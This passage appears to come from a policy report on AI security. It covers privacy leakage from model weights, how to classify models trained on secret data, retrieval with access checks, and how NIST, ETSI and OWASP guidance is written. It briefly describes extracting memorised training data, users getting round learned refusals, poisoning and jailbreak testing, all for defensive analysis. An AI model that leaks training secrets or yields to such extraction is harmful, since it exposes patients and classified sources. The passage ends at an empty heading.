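Brännvall and colleagues describe their work as a position paper and evaluated no test methods for it. They also have some stake in the subject, since their institute, RISE, helps develop the testing tool LeakPro. Nobody has yet shown that validated tests would lead to better decisions about release.

The hardest problem may be knowing whether a test validated on some models will work on a new one. A laboratory can expect the next sample of milk to behave much like its reference samples, but how well an attack on a model works depends on the data, the design and the training, as GRAIMATTER's experiments with settings showed. Planting canaries in the hospitals' own training data helps only if the canaries resemble the patients most at risk. Laboratories in other fields have arrangements for comparing their tests, but Brännvall and colleagues know of none for re-identification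 tests. They call for an open library of reference cases and a body with the authority to vet tests.

A larger test can detect leaks that affect a smaller percentage of notes, but it can also miss leaks that affect more people. The hospital's test of 1,000 notes could miss a leak of fewer than about seven notes. With 10,000 notes the number is about 13, and with 100,000 it is about 36. The draft guidelines require protection for every individual, so a test that measures leakage across a whole dataset cannot show by itself that a model meets them.

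### Should the weights stay inside?

The best argument for keeping a model's weights inside the organisation is that releasing them cannot be undone. If somebody invents a stronger attack in 2030, an organisation that runs the model as a service can restrict it, retrain it or shut it down, though it cannot take back answers the model has already given. It can do nothing about weights that strangers downloaded in 2027. More training data is only a partial remedy. FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025) reports that researchers in Finland and Japan found that models trained on larger datasets were less vulnerable to identification of their training data, but that the datasets needed to remove the risk effectively would be impractically large.

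Dementias Platform UK's *AI Risk Report* recommends exporting models as little as possible without hindering research. It lists three reasons researchers want to export models: to publish them so that others can check the work, to train them further on outside data, and to use them in clinics. According to the report, none of these necessarily requires export. For example, other researchers could apply to use a published model inside the environment, as they already do for data derived from patients' records.

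This works reasonably well for checking results. A critic who suspects that the discharge model leaves out allergies could test it inside the environment, although she would have to wait for approval and might not be able to bring her own patients' notes. Checking is harder if the team has to delete its weights when the project ends. A critic who later doubted the findings would need access to the original data and money to repeat the training, and the new model would differ somewhat from the old one, so it might not settle her doubts. The environment's operators could avoid this by keeping a copy of the weights after the team's access ends, if the rules allow it.

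Further training is harder to arrange. The outside data may be in another secure environment that does not let data leave either, so one of the two has to release something. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own notes and shares only updates to a common model. But Sweden's data protection authority examined one such project between two healthcare providers and could not rule out that they would gain access to each other's personal data, because either could attack the jointly trained model. The authority said its conclusion did not apply to every form of federated learning.

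Patients lose the most when a useful model cannot reach a clinic. A query service could give the clinic summaries without sharing the weights, but somebody would have to keep it running day and night, and research environments are not usually built for that. The clinic would also have to send its patients' notes to an outside system. A strict rule protects the people whose records trained the model, but part of the burden falls on other patients, who may never know that a model could have helped them.

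The case for retention is therefore strongest for large generative models trained on detailed records without a formal privacy guarantee, such as the hospitals' discharge model. The hospitals could offer that model to a few clinics as a monitored service, and release the simple readmission formula after an independent assessor has checked it. If they later trained a discharge model with strong differential privacy for each patient, they would have a much better case for releasing its weights, provided it still wrote good summaries.

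## Rules for models trained on classified data

The hospitals had to ask whether anybody could identify a patient from a model's weights. A government that trains a model on secret documents also has to decide which of its own staff may use the model, because most of them may read only some of the documents. US rules specify in detail who may read a secret document, but applying them to a file of weights takes some interpretation.

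### How classification works

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets out the US system for classifying information. Authorised officials choose a level according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

A clearance makes someone eligible to see information at a given level, but they must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their official work requires the specific information. For some subjects, such as the identities of informants, agencies add compartments that admit only people approved for that subject. Two analysts with Top Secret clearances may therefore have no right to read each other's files.

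Most people who mark documents do derivative classification, which means they carry over an existing decision about secrecy instead of making a new one. For example, an analyst who summarises a Secret report copies its marking onto her summary. If she uses several sources, she also lists them and applies the longest period of secrecy that any of them carries. The order's definition covers paraphrasing a source, restating it, or "generating in new form" what it contains.

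Under classification by compilation, an authorised official can classify a combination of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and if disclosing that connection would do enough damage. For example, an unclassified list of a naval base's deliveries and an unclassified list of its staff's leave dates might together reveal when a submarine will sail.

### What level should the weights carry?

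The order covers information in any physical form, so a passage from a Top Secret report is still Top Secret after a model has memorised it. If a user gets the model to reproduce the passage, that output is also Top Secret.

Concluding that the whole weights file is Top Secret requires a further inference. The case for it is that training looks a lot like generating information in a new form, and nobody can point to the part of the file that holds a particular report. However, the order classifies information, not everything made using it. A spelling corrector trained on Top Secret reports might retain only how words are spelled, and classifying it would keep a useful tool from people who could safely have it.

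Handling rules probably decide most cases before anyone settles the theoretical questions. Weights trained on a Top Secret network start out on that network, and before they can move to a Secret one, an official would have to be satisfied that the file contains nothing above Secret. The official couldn't check this by reading the weights, and a leakage test may miss something. The cautious default is therefore to protect the weights at the highest classification level in the training data and under every compartment that applies to that data.

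This default causes problems when labels are wrong. Suppose an agency trains a model on 100,000 documents marked Secret, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of actually being Top Secret. The chance that the training data contains at least one Top Secret document is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%. If the chance per document is 1 in 10,000, the agency should expect about ten such documents. It could discover the mistake months later and have to restrict access for everyone with only a Secret clearance.

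#### What officials have said

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the US National Archives, oversees how agencies handle classified information. In a notice of 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that existing rules on storage, access and sharing apply in full to AI systems. It prohibited staff from entering classified information into a system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment without the right accreditation. The notice does not address the classification level of model weights trained on classified documents.

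ISOO also described several types of AI system for agencies to consider. An "open" system can keep learning from its users and surroundings, a "closed" one changes only when its developers change it, and an "asymmetric" one takes in outside information but does not pass on what users type. These distinctions help an agency work out whether one user's questions could show up in answers to another. They are less useful for protecting classified training data, because a closed system may have learned it before being closed. ISOO also described closed systems as giving predictable, consistent answers, which is often untrue of language models.

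*Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says that a model "inherits the sensitivity" of the data used to train and retrain it. ANSSI advises organisations to assume that anyone with access to a trained model could get at its training data, and to train a model only on data that its users are allowed to see. It also advises letting models share graphics processors, the chips that run them, only if the models have the same sensitivity and security requirements.

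ANSSI wrote this guidance for companies and public bodies with any kind of sensitive data, so it is not a French rule on classified information. It is also only a recommendation, although ANSSI points French public administrations to a binding government rule on cloud hosting. CERT-FR (2026), the French government's computer emergency response team, still refers readers to the guide. Under ANSSI's principle, an American model's weights would have the highest classification level found in its training data, but US agencies don't have to follow that principle.

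A similar question arises in surveillance law, because US intelligence agencies must follow special rules when they collect information about people, including limits on how long they keep it. Feldman (2026) writes in *The Collection Fallacy* that without the interim guidance agencies received in 2024, an agency that bought a commercial model could arguably have "collected" all the personal data used to train it. The retention limits would then have applied to the model, even though nobody could delete one person's details from it. An agency could consistently hold that buying a model does not amount to collecting its training data and still restrict access to a model trained on its own secrets, because the restriction is based on what a user could extract rather than on what the agency has acquired.

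### What level should the answers carry?

Someone who gets a summary from a trained model usually cannot tell which documents influenced it, so they cannot mark it according to its sources, as an analyst can when writing one by hand. The simplest policy is to mark every answer at the model's own classification level until a person reviews it. Under this policy, a model trained on Top Secret files would have all its answers marked Top Secret, even those to routine questions such as when the canteen opens. Staff who see many such markings may stop taking them seriously.

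The NSA and its partners advise classifying a model's output at the same level as its input. This works when the model summarises a document the user has supplied. It is less useful when the model was trained on classified data, because an unclassified question can produce an answer containing a Secret fact stored in the weights.

A model's answers can also contain secrets that were in none of its training documents. A model trained on the naval base's delivery records and leave dates could infer the sailing date. An authorised official might classify that answer by compilation, even though every source was unclassified. But someone would first have to notice the problem, and a user who does not know the date is secret has no reason to report it.

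A post on Canisius, a university blog site, considers having a model on a Top Secret network check the answers of a model on a Secret network for Top Secret information. The post argues that if the checker found any, the Secret model would itself become Top Secret, and staff would have to take it offline and wipe the machine. This is the blogger's inference, not an official rule. A positive result could also leak Top Secret information, because if the Secret model had only made a lucky guess, the result would confirm it to anyone who saw it. The result would therefore need to go to a security officer with a Top Secret clearance instead of to the user.

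### Reading a document compared with learning from it

A model can use a classified document without being trained on it by looking the document up when a user asks a question, as the retailer's assistant did with the returns policy. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes companies that build such systems for US defence and intelligence agencies.

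1. The system confirms who the user is and looks up her clearance, compartments and current tasks.
2. It searches only the documents that she may read.
3. It passes the best matches to the model.
4. The model writes an answer from them.
5. The system marks the answer according to the passages used and lists them as sources.
6. It deletes the question and answer at the end of the session, or keeps them in a log with the same protection.

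The model's weights do not change at any point. The next user starts with the same model and a different set of permitted documents.

Step 2 is not possible once a model has been trained on the documents, because what it learned from each one is spread through the weights that it uses to answer every user. ANSSI concludes that the structure of neural networks makes it impossible to manage users' access rights to training data, whereas an organisation can manage access to documents that the model looks up, if its storage software supports this. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about a compartment, but a user may be able to get round the refusal because it is learned behaviour. The retrieval system instead uses ordinary code to withhold the document.

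Retrieval can also leak classified information. The system has to check access rights before it searches. If it searches everything and removes forbidden documents afterwards, a message such as "three results hidden" could confirm that a secret programme exists. The logs, temporary copies and search index also contain classified text. ANSSI warns that some organisations reuse users' questions and the model's answers for later training. A classified passage retrieved through a properly checked search could then end up in the model's weights, so ANSSI wants organisations to reconsider access rights each time they retrain.

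Retrieval can't replace every kind of training. An analyst can look up a report on a new missile launcher, but a model that has to recognise the launcher in blurred satellite images generally needs to learn from many examples. Training can also teach a language model an agency's abbreviations and writing style. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst whom German interviewed, calls the choice "kind of a Catch-22", because a model trained on enough classified data to do its job also holds too much sensitive information.

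### Two offices with different compartments

Suppose a navy has a patrol office that plans submarine routes and a sources office that handles informants. Each has 40 staff, all with Top Secret clearances. The patrol office's compartment holds 20,000 documents, including a list of the pumps installed in each submarine. The sources office's compartment also holds 20,000, including an informant's report that a foreign navy can now hear one type of pump. Everybody may read another 60,000 general documents. Five additional managers have access to both compartments, for a total of 85 people.

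#### One shared model

The navy could train one model on all 100,000 documents. The model could connect the report with the list and warn that four submarines are easy to detect. No single document contains that warning, which could save lives.

Under the cautious default, only the five managers could use this model. If the navy let all 85 people use it, a patrol planner might ask why the model keeps recommending repairs to a certain pump and learn that somebody inside the foreign navy is passing on information. An output filter that blocks the informant's name would miss this, because the answer need not include the name. A planner who knows a few details of an operation might also be able to get the model to copy out reports about it, much as Ronaghi and colleagues used appointment details to extract patients' notes.

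#### Separate models

The navy could instead train a separate model for each office on the general documents and that office's compartment. Neither model could reveal the other office's secrets unless somebody had misfiled a document. The managers could use both models, but neither model alone could connect the report with the list.

Separate models also become expensive as compartments multiply. With ten compartments, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of access, including no access, and building a model for each would be impractical. Ten models with one compartment each would be more manageable, but a person with access to six compartments would have to ask the same question six times and combine the answers herself.

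#### Retrieval with access checks

In the third design, all 85 people use one model that was not trained on data from either compartment, and the system searches only what each person is allowed to read. A manager who asks which submarines the foreign navy can hear gets an answer drawn from both compartments and marked with both. If a patrol planner asks the same question, the system does not use the informant's report.

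| | One shared model | Separate models | Retrieval with access checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it safely | The five managers | Each office uses its own model, and the managers use both | All 85 people |
| Connecting the report with the pump list | The model can do it for any user | A manager has to do it | The model can do it for a manager |
| A planner moves to another job | The navy can only block or allow the whole model | The navy blocks her from the patrol model | The navy changes her document permissions |
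| A document was in the wrong compartment | The managers may see both compartments, so little changes | The navy withdraws and retrains the affected model | The navy corrects the label and checks the logs to see who received the text |

Retrieval seems the best choice for the navy's written documents. It still leaves the four submarines at risk if no manager thinks to ask about pumps. That problem predates AI, since compartments deliberately prevent some useful connections along with the harmful ones. The navy could let only the managers use the shared model and have them pass on a warning that conceals the source.

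The navy could also combine training and retrieval. It could train a model on the 60,000 general documents, so that the model learns the navy's vocabulary, and use retrieval for the compartments. This would fit ANSSI's advice to train only on what users may see. The navy would first need to check whether the general documents reveal anything sensitive in combination, because the model would be trained on more of them than any employee has read.

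### The Pentagon's plan of March 2026

In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review*, citing an unnamed defence official, reported that the US Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War) was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, generative models from major companies were already answering questions in classified settings, including for the analysis of targets in Iran, but had not been trained on the classified material. Earlier training contracts had covered older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

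The official said training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, on a copy of the company's model. The department would keep ownership of its data. Company employees would see the data only in rare cases and with a suitable clearance. Before using anything classified, the department would test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

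These safeguards mostly protect the data from outsiders and from the companies. Training a copy keeps the secrets out of the version the company sells to the public. Owning the data does not automatically determine who controls the new weights, so the contracts would need to cover the weights too. The trial on satellite images could show whether training makes a model more useful, but a performance test does not measure leakage. The department could also test for leakage in the trial by planting invented secrets in the unclassified data and checking whether users could extract them.

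Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised a problem that none of these safeguards addresses. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, he was less worried about secrets reaching the public than about them spreading inside the department. If several parts of the department shared one model, people could receive information they weren't cleared to see. This is the same problem as with the navy's shared model, but on a much larger scale.

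Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, made a point similar to German's. He said that an analyst who works on Iraq should not read secret informants' reports about Chinese military technology, but could ask a model trained on all of them. Raymond runs a company that prepares documents for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument is consistent with the research on memorisation, but that research does not support the stronger claim that a user could extract every file a model was trained on.

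German reported on 11 April 2026 that the department's own chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, had attracted more than a million users since its launch in December 2025 but could handle only unclassified work. An official told German that the department wanted to deploy AI tools at all classification levels, but declined to give a timeline or describe the software design. The official was talking about using AI tools, so the statement does not show whether the department had decided to train any on classified data.

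### The Pentagon's guide to AI cybersecurity

The department already had general guidance on securing AI. The second version of its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), issued in July 2025, applies to any AI system the department uses or operates. It consists of advice and best practices, with references to binding policies where they exist. Parts of the department can adapt the advice to their own missions.

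The guide leaves differences between classification levels to other policies, and refers people who work with compartmented intelligence to the existing defence and intelligence rules. It also calls for system owners to categorise their systems, which is separate from classifying them. Owners rate how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, then choose controls to match. A Secret system that commanders need constantly might need stronger protection against outages than a Top Secret archive that historians consult once a month.

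#### Checking combinations and outputs

DoD recommends that data security plans cover the risks of aggregating information. Security staff, data scientists, data owners and classification officials should discuss these risks together. For example, a patrol office's data scientist might know that a model can connect fuel deliveries with leave dates, but only a classification official can decide whether that connection is secret.

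System owners should also examine a system's outputs and consider whether the system needs a different category. DoD recommends this at least every time the system comes up for reauthorisation. These reviews would catch some cases in which a model reveals more than its individual sources do. But reviewers see only the outputs they think to request, and a model may have revealed the submarines' schedule long before the next review.

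#### Who approves the model

Every DoD system needs an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official accepts the remaining risk. For an AI system, this authorisation covers the infrastructure that hosts the model. The model goes through a lighter assessment, and the team adds the results to the infrastructure's file. Putting a new model on an approved system usually does not require a new authorisation, though the official can demand one and should if the risk has changed.

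This saves time when a team replaces one image classifier with a slightly better one, but it could hide an important change when the training data is classified. Suppose the navy replaces a commercial model with one trained on the sources office's reports. The servers, users and software stay the same, but patrol planners can now query a model whose training data includes information about informants. The authorising official should treat this as a change in risk. Under the guide, the evidence should include the model's training background, so she would have the information she needs if the team has recorded it properly.

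Two other recommendations need care for the same reason. DoD advises teams to store models in a secure catalogue so that others can find them and adapt them to new missions. It also encourages organisations to share their security evidence so that a second team does not have to repeat the tests. The tests might show that a model withstands attacks from patrol planners, who are allowed to see everything in its training data, without showing what would happen if another office used it. A catalogue entry should therefore list every classification level and compartment in the training data, and the catalogue should hide the entry from people who are not allowed to know that one of those compartments exists.

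#### Controls and disposal

The guide's tables list suggested controls for threats such as membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data. The controls come from a catalogue for national security systems and include penetration tests, limits on where information can flow, filters on outputs and records of where data came from. The tables also assign each control to the infrastructure, the model or both. They do not give a threshold for acceptable leakage, and DoD acknowledges that there is no single answer to how much evidence about a model is enough.

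When a system is retired, DoD wants its staff to dispose of the weights and test results as well as the data. For data stored in a cloud, they destroy the encryption keys. The inclusion of weights is strong evidence that the department regards old ones as potentially sensitive. It does not mean that every set of weights has the highest classification found in its training data, because an organisation may have good reasons to destroy an unclassified model too.

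### Controlled unclassified information and data centres

Much government information is sensitive but not classified. Personnel records, some technical drawings and details of police investigations can be controlled unclassified information, or CUI, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Reading CUI does not require a security clearance. Agencies may share it when doing so serves a lawful government purpose and no other restriction applies.

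ISOO's notice covers both classified information and CUI. For example, an employee may not paste a CUI document into a public chatbot. ISOO advises agencies to involve their technology, security, classification and CUI staff in deciding which AI systems may receive such data, and to update their policies to match.

Read literally, the prohibition excludes CUI from any AI system connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control, which could cause trouble for agencies that use commercial clouds. DoD, however, allows approved cloud services to hold CUI if they meet additional security requirements, known as Impact Level 4. ISOO may have meant to exclude only connections to unapproved environments, which would be compatible with DoD's position. An agency that relies on a commercial cloud would be wise to ask ISOO whether the prohibition applies to it.

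Training on CUI raises the same difficulty as training on data from several compartments. A model trained on personnel files and police records could reveal both to a user who has a lawful purpose for seeing only one of them. Keeping the documents out of training and retrieving them when needed lets the agency check each request. Many CUI documents together may also reveal something that deserves classification, and an agency that discovers this after training could have a classified model on an unclassified network.

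Both kinds of training depend on the security of the buildings and machines used. NIST's draft SP 800-239 deals with AI data centres. Locked server rooms, isolated networks and reliable hardware can stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights, but they can't prevent a patrol planner with a valid password from asking the model about an informant. The navy would therefore still have to decide, before training begins, what the model may learn.

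## How security guidance for machine learning is written and revised

NIST's advice on AI data centres, its latest attack taxonomy and the European guidelines on anonymous data are all still drafts. An organisation that wants to use such documents needs to know how settled they are and who had a say in them. Both depend largely on who writes them. NIST publishes drafts and invites comments. The UK government wrote a code and took it to ETSI, a European standards organisation. Security agencies write joint advice among themselves, and OWASP's volunteers edit theirs in public.

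| | NIST | UK government and ETSI | Security agencies | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | NIST staff, often with outside researchers | UK officials, then an ETSI committee | One or more agencies, with partners | Volunteers |
| Who can comment | Anybody, at several stages | The public in a UK consultation, then ETSI members and national standards bodies | Usually only people the agencies consult | Anybody, at any time |
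| Who approves | NIST | The committee approves a specification; national bodies vote on a European standard | Each agency that puts its name to the text | The project's leaders |
| How long it takes | Over 14 months for the control overlays, with no full draft yet | About ten months from the code to the European standard | About five months from a workshop to published practices in one recent case | No fixed timetable |
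| What comes out | Taxonomies, overlays and profiles | A standard with numbered provisions | Short documents of advice | Web pages and test guides |

### NIST's control overlays

On 14 August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing overlays, which would adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to AI. It also opened a Slack channel where anyone could talk to the staff in charge. According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST argued that AI brings distinct risks to models and training data, but that organisations could address them with controls they already know. NIST planned to release the first overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025.

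On 8 January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of one overlay, for predictive AI. NIST included sample entries, left placeholders for the rest, and asked for feedback by 13 February. The outline also described a planned series of five reports. The first would explain the method, and the others would cover predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents, in that order. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources.

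On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), to comply with the previous month's executive order. The updated project page still had only the January outline and no full draft. The hospital in the earlier example would need the generative overlay, which is third in the planned series and may not be available to it for a long time.

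#### How an overlay adapts a control

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select a control from the catalogue, change its wording, add guidance, or fill in a value the catalogue leaves open. NIST staff start with the attacks in the 2025 taxonomy and match them to controls. They then note which of those controls an organisation should already have, assuming it has adopted the catalogue's standard set for systems where a breach would do moderate harm. Finally, they tailor the controls to the type of AI.

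The outline lists penetration testing (CA-8) and a separate control for penetration tests by developers as candidates, but has no tailored text for either. The closest worked example is vulnerability scanning (RA-5). One of NIST's scenarios is a company that uses a model to screen job applications and updates the model after seeing which applicants it hires. The draft entry on scanning would work as follows for that company.

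| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Already in the standard set? | Yes |
| Stage of the model's life | All stages |
| Assumption | The company can build on its existing scanning tools and processes |
| When to scan | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or the training process, and at intervals based on a risk assessment |
| Added guidance | Consider how to cover machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, computing resources and model files |
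| Related attacks | Two numbered entries in the 2025 taxonomy |

This is more helpful than telling the company to scan as often as it chooses, but a company that retrains its model every week would still have to decide whether each retraining is a "significant" change. The scan might also find an outdated library but miss a batch of false applications that somebody had submitted to distort the model.

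An entry for penetration testing could follow the same pattern. It might call for a test before deployment and after each significant change, with testers submitting hostile CVs as well as attacking the servers. Until NIST writes that entry, organisations have to work out these details themselves, as the retailer did.

Some of the sample entries apply a control more broadly than usual. For example, preventing exfiltration usually means stopping files from leaving a network, but the draft extends it to information about the model and its training data that an attacker could extract by using the application. The draft also suggests that how often to test should depend on how sensitive the data is and how important the system is.

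The outline tailors 11 controls and names 48 more as candidates, including input validation, provenance and differential privacy. All 11 entries add guidance, but only the one on scanning also fills in a value, and none changes the requirement itself, so an auditor would have few new things to check. The overlay would mainly help security staff who know the catalogue well but know little about machine learning. It would also add controls to their list, since six of the 11 are not in the standard set. NIST asked reviewers whether the catalogue itself needs new controls, so the full draft could give auditors more to check.

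### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also writing a profile that applies its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework describes outcomes, such as detecting an intrusion or recovering from one, and a profile helps organisations decide which to prioritise. For example, the profile might help the retailer decide that keeping a list of all its AI systems is urgent, while an overlay would help it choose controls for the customer-service assistant.

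The first version of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was published in December 2025. Two of its nine authors were at NIST and seven at MITRE. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It followed a concept paper in February 2025, a workshop in April, and three public working sessions in August and September. NIST called the draft "preliminary" because it wanted reactions to the general direction before writing a full draft for comment. For instance, NIST asked whether readers preferred the three subjects side by side, as in the draft's about 70 pages of tables, or separately.

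NIST reported that more than 6,500 people had joined the profile's community of interest. By the end of the 45-day comment period in January 2026, it had received over 1,400 comments, including those made at a second workshop. Even if each comment came from a different member, more than three-quarters of the members did not comment.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy submitted comments from two coalitions it runs, both of which supported the project. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported complaints that the draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. NIST's planned overlay on agents would cover such systems, but anyone who reads only the profile would not find that advice.

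NIST's staff then grouped the comments by topic and took proposed answers back to the community. A discussion paper for a working session on 28 April 2026 covered changes to the profile's contents (NIST, 2026), and a paper for the session on 12 May covered how easy the profile was to use (NIST, 2026). The project is now called the Cyber SI Profile, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page gives its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST had planned to release the full public draft in 2026. Its *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) leaves room for a second public draft before the final version, so organisations may have to work from drafts for some time.

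### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government moved faster by writing the text before taking it to a standards organisation. It consulted the public on a draft in 2024 and published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI at the end of January 2025. In April, ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, with the same 13 principles and five phases. A technical specification needs only approval from the responsible ETSI committee.

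Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) reported that the specification looked indistinguishable from the British code, although ETSI did not mention the UK's role in its announcement. ETSI then issued a statement crediting the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and National Cyber Security Centre with writing the "precursor guidance".

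ETSI turned the specification into a European standard through a procedure in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI published the standard, EN 304 223, the same month. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

The content seems to have changed little between versions. Infosecurity Magazine counted 72 items in the April specification, and the final standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also has 72. The final standard's definition of end-users still refers to expectations set by "the voluntary Code", a phrase that makes sense only in the British original.

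#### What the 13 principles require

The principles follow an AI system from design to disposal.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats. 2. Design for security as well as performance. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. |
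| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected. |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. |

Under each principle, numbered provisions assign duties to developers, system operators (organisations that deploy a system) and data custodians (those that control the data and permissions). The hospital would have all three roles because it adapted a model, uses it on its own wards and controls the patient notes. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. By that measure, 49 of the 72 provisions contain a requirement and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

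The hospital would have to protect its notes against unauthorised access, check and clean them, and repeat the checks whenever it revised the model in response to feedback. It could keep training notes only in its development and training environments, so it could not leave a copy on the server that runs the finished model. It would also have to make sure the model's intended use suited the sensitivity of the notes. When it retired the model, it would have to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

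The documentation rules are more specific. Developers must keep an audit trail and publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they share. If they train on public data, they must record where it came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends recording at least the web address and the date and time of each download, because developers usually discover poisoning after training, if they discover it at all. If a developer learned in June that an attacker had controlled a website in March, these records would let the developer check whether the training data included pages downloaded from that site that month.

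As part of a security assessment, developers must test everything they release, and operators must test again before deployment. Four of the six provisions on testing are recommendations, including using independent testers with relevant skills, sharing the findings with operators, and checking whether a model's answers reveal its training data. A separate provision recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing it again.

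### Joint advice and volunteer projects

Security agencies can publish faster because they don't have to run a public consultation. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten practices on highly capable agents in October 2026, five months after NIST's workshop on AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says NIST's AI centre developed the document with the other two agencies. A task group in a NIST consortium provided feedback. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, NIST had planned that group for organisations that develop and evaluate such agents.

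The same workshop also led NIST to plan a revision of SP 800-61, its main guide to handling security incidents, which a hospital or retailer would use. The revision may add a section on harm from AI that misbehaves without being attacked. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines, whereas the agencies published a short document for a small group of developers within months.

Agencies can also correct their advice after publishing it. The Australian Signals Directorate revised its October 2025 guidance on AI supply chains five months later. Its partners had to agree to the new text, but it did not have to restart a formal standards procedure.

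OWASP's volunteers work more like open-source software developers. Anybody can propose a change to the AI Exchange, usually through GitHub, and the project's leaders decide what to accept. Volunteers can add a new attack as soon as somebody describes it well, but a web page may change between the day a company signs a contract based on it and the day testing starts. OWASP's AI Testing Guide has numbered versions, so a contract can name one of them.

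Volunteers also influence more formal documents. ETSI lists background references under most of its 13 principles, and the AI Exchange appears under ten, more than any other source. An organisation can conform to the standard without following these references, but readers can turn to them for help.

### How fast NIST revises its attack taxonomy

NIST took more than four years to turn the first draft of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning into a finished edition, but has since released a new edition or draft every year or two. It announced the first draft in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019) on 30 October 2019 and gave the public until 16 December to comment. It announced the finished edition in January 2024. The next edition came out in 2025, and the draft of its successor on 9 November 2026.

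The taxonomy can still fall far behind, as it did with attacks on agents. CAISI published its tests of agent hijacking in January 2025, but that year's edition of the taxonomy covered the subject only briefly. NIST did not focus a version on agents until the draft of November 2026, 22 months after those tests. During that time, companies were already giving agents access to email and payment systems.

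Slow revision matters less for basic definitions, such as that of evasion, which new kinds of model have not changed. But an organisation that uses the taxonomy as a checklist of threats could miss a class of attack for two years.

Delays also affect documents that depend on the taxonomy. ETSI's December 2025 standard refers to the 2023 edition, although the 2025 edition was already available. NIST's overlay outline numbers attacks as the 2025 edition does. If the new taxonomy changes those numbers or adds attacks that matter to predictive AI, NIST staff will have to redo part of the matching before they finish the overlay.

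### Speed, precision and influence

#### Does consultation improve the text?

The main argument for consultation is that outsiders notice mistakes. For example, if the security agencies had published a draft of their May 2025 sheet, the researchers whose Wikipedia figure it used might well have asked them to add the missing caution.

But a long procedure does not catch every mistake. ETSI's standard defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems. This is probably a drafting error, or at least a confusing way to describe people affected indirectly, and it remained in the text after a three-month vote. National bodies may be reluctant to delay a complete text over details when they can only accept or reject it.

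NIST invites comments much earlier, when they can still change the plan. For example, it reduced the scenarios in the predictive overlay from four to two between the concept paper and the outline. But the hospital has no overlay to use while the discussion continues. For a new attack, quick advice that the agencies can correct later seems better than a careful document that takes two years. Definitions and controls that other people will build into contracts and software deserve more time, because those people have to redo their work after every change.

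#### General wording or testable requirements?

Some of ETSI's requirements are easy to check, such as the one for developers to publish hashes for their models. Others are so broad that nobody could meet them fully. One provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but none of the models in Gray Swan's later competition withstood every attack. Another provision accepts that some risk will remain despite the controls, so an assessor would presumably look for a reasonable effort.

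The requirement to test has a similar weakness, because ETSI does not set a minimum number of attempts or say how capable the testers must be. A retailer could claim to have tested its assistant whether its staff spent an afternoon typing in old jailbreaks or it hired two experts for ten days. A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether a system meets the standard, and more precise tests could go there.

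Exact numbers have drawbacks too. Two inspectors who applied the pass marks in China's standard for generative AI would probably reach the same verdict, but a dataset with a rare backdoor could still pass, and a developer might stop looking for problems once its data had passed. A number is most useful when it describes the effort or the evidence, such as how many attacks the testers tried, because it can reveal a weak test without implying that the system is safe. General wording lasts longer, since a duty to test for poisoning still applies when somebody invents a new kind of poisoning.

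#### Expertise and influence

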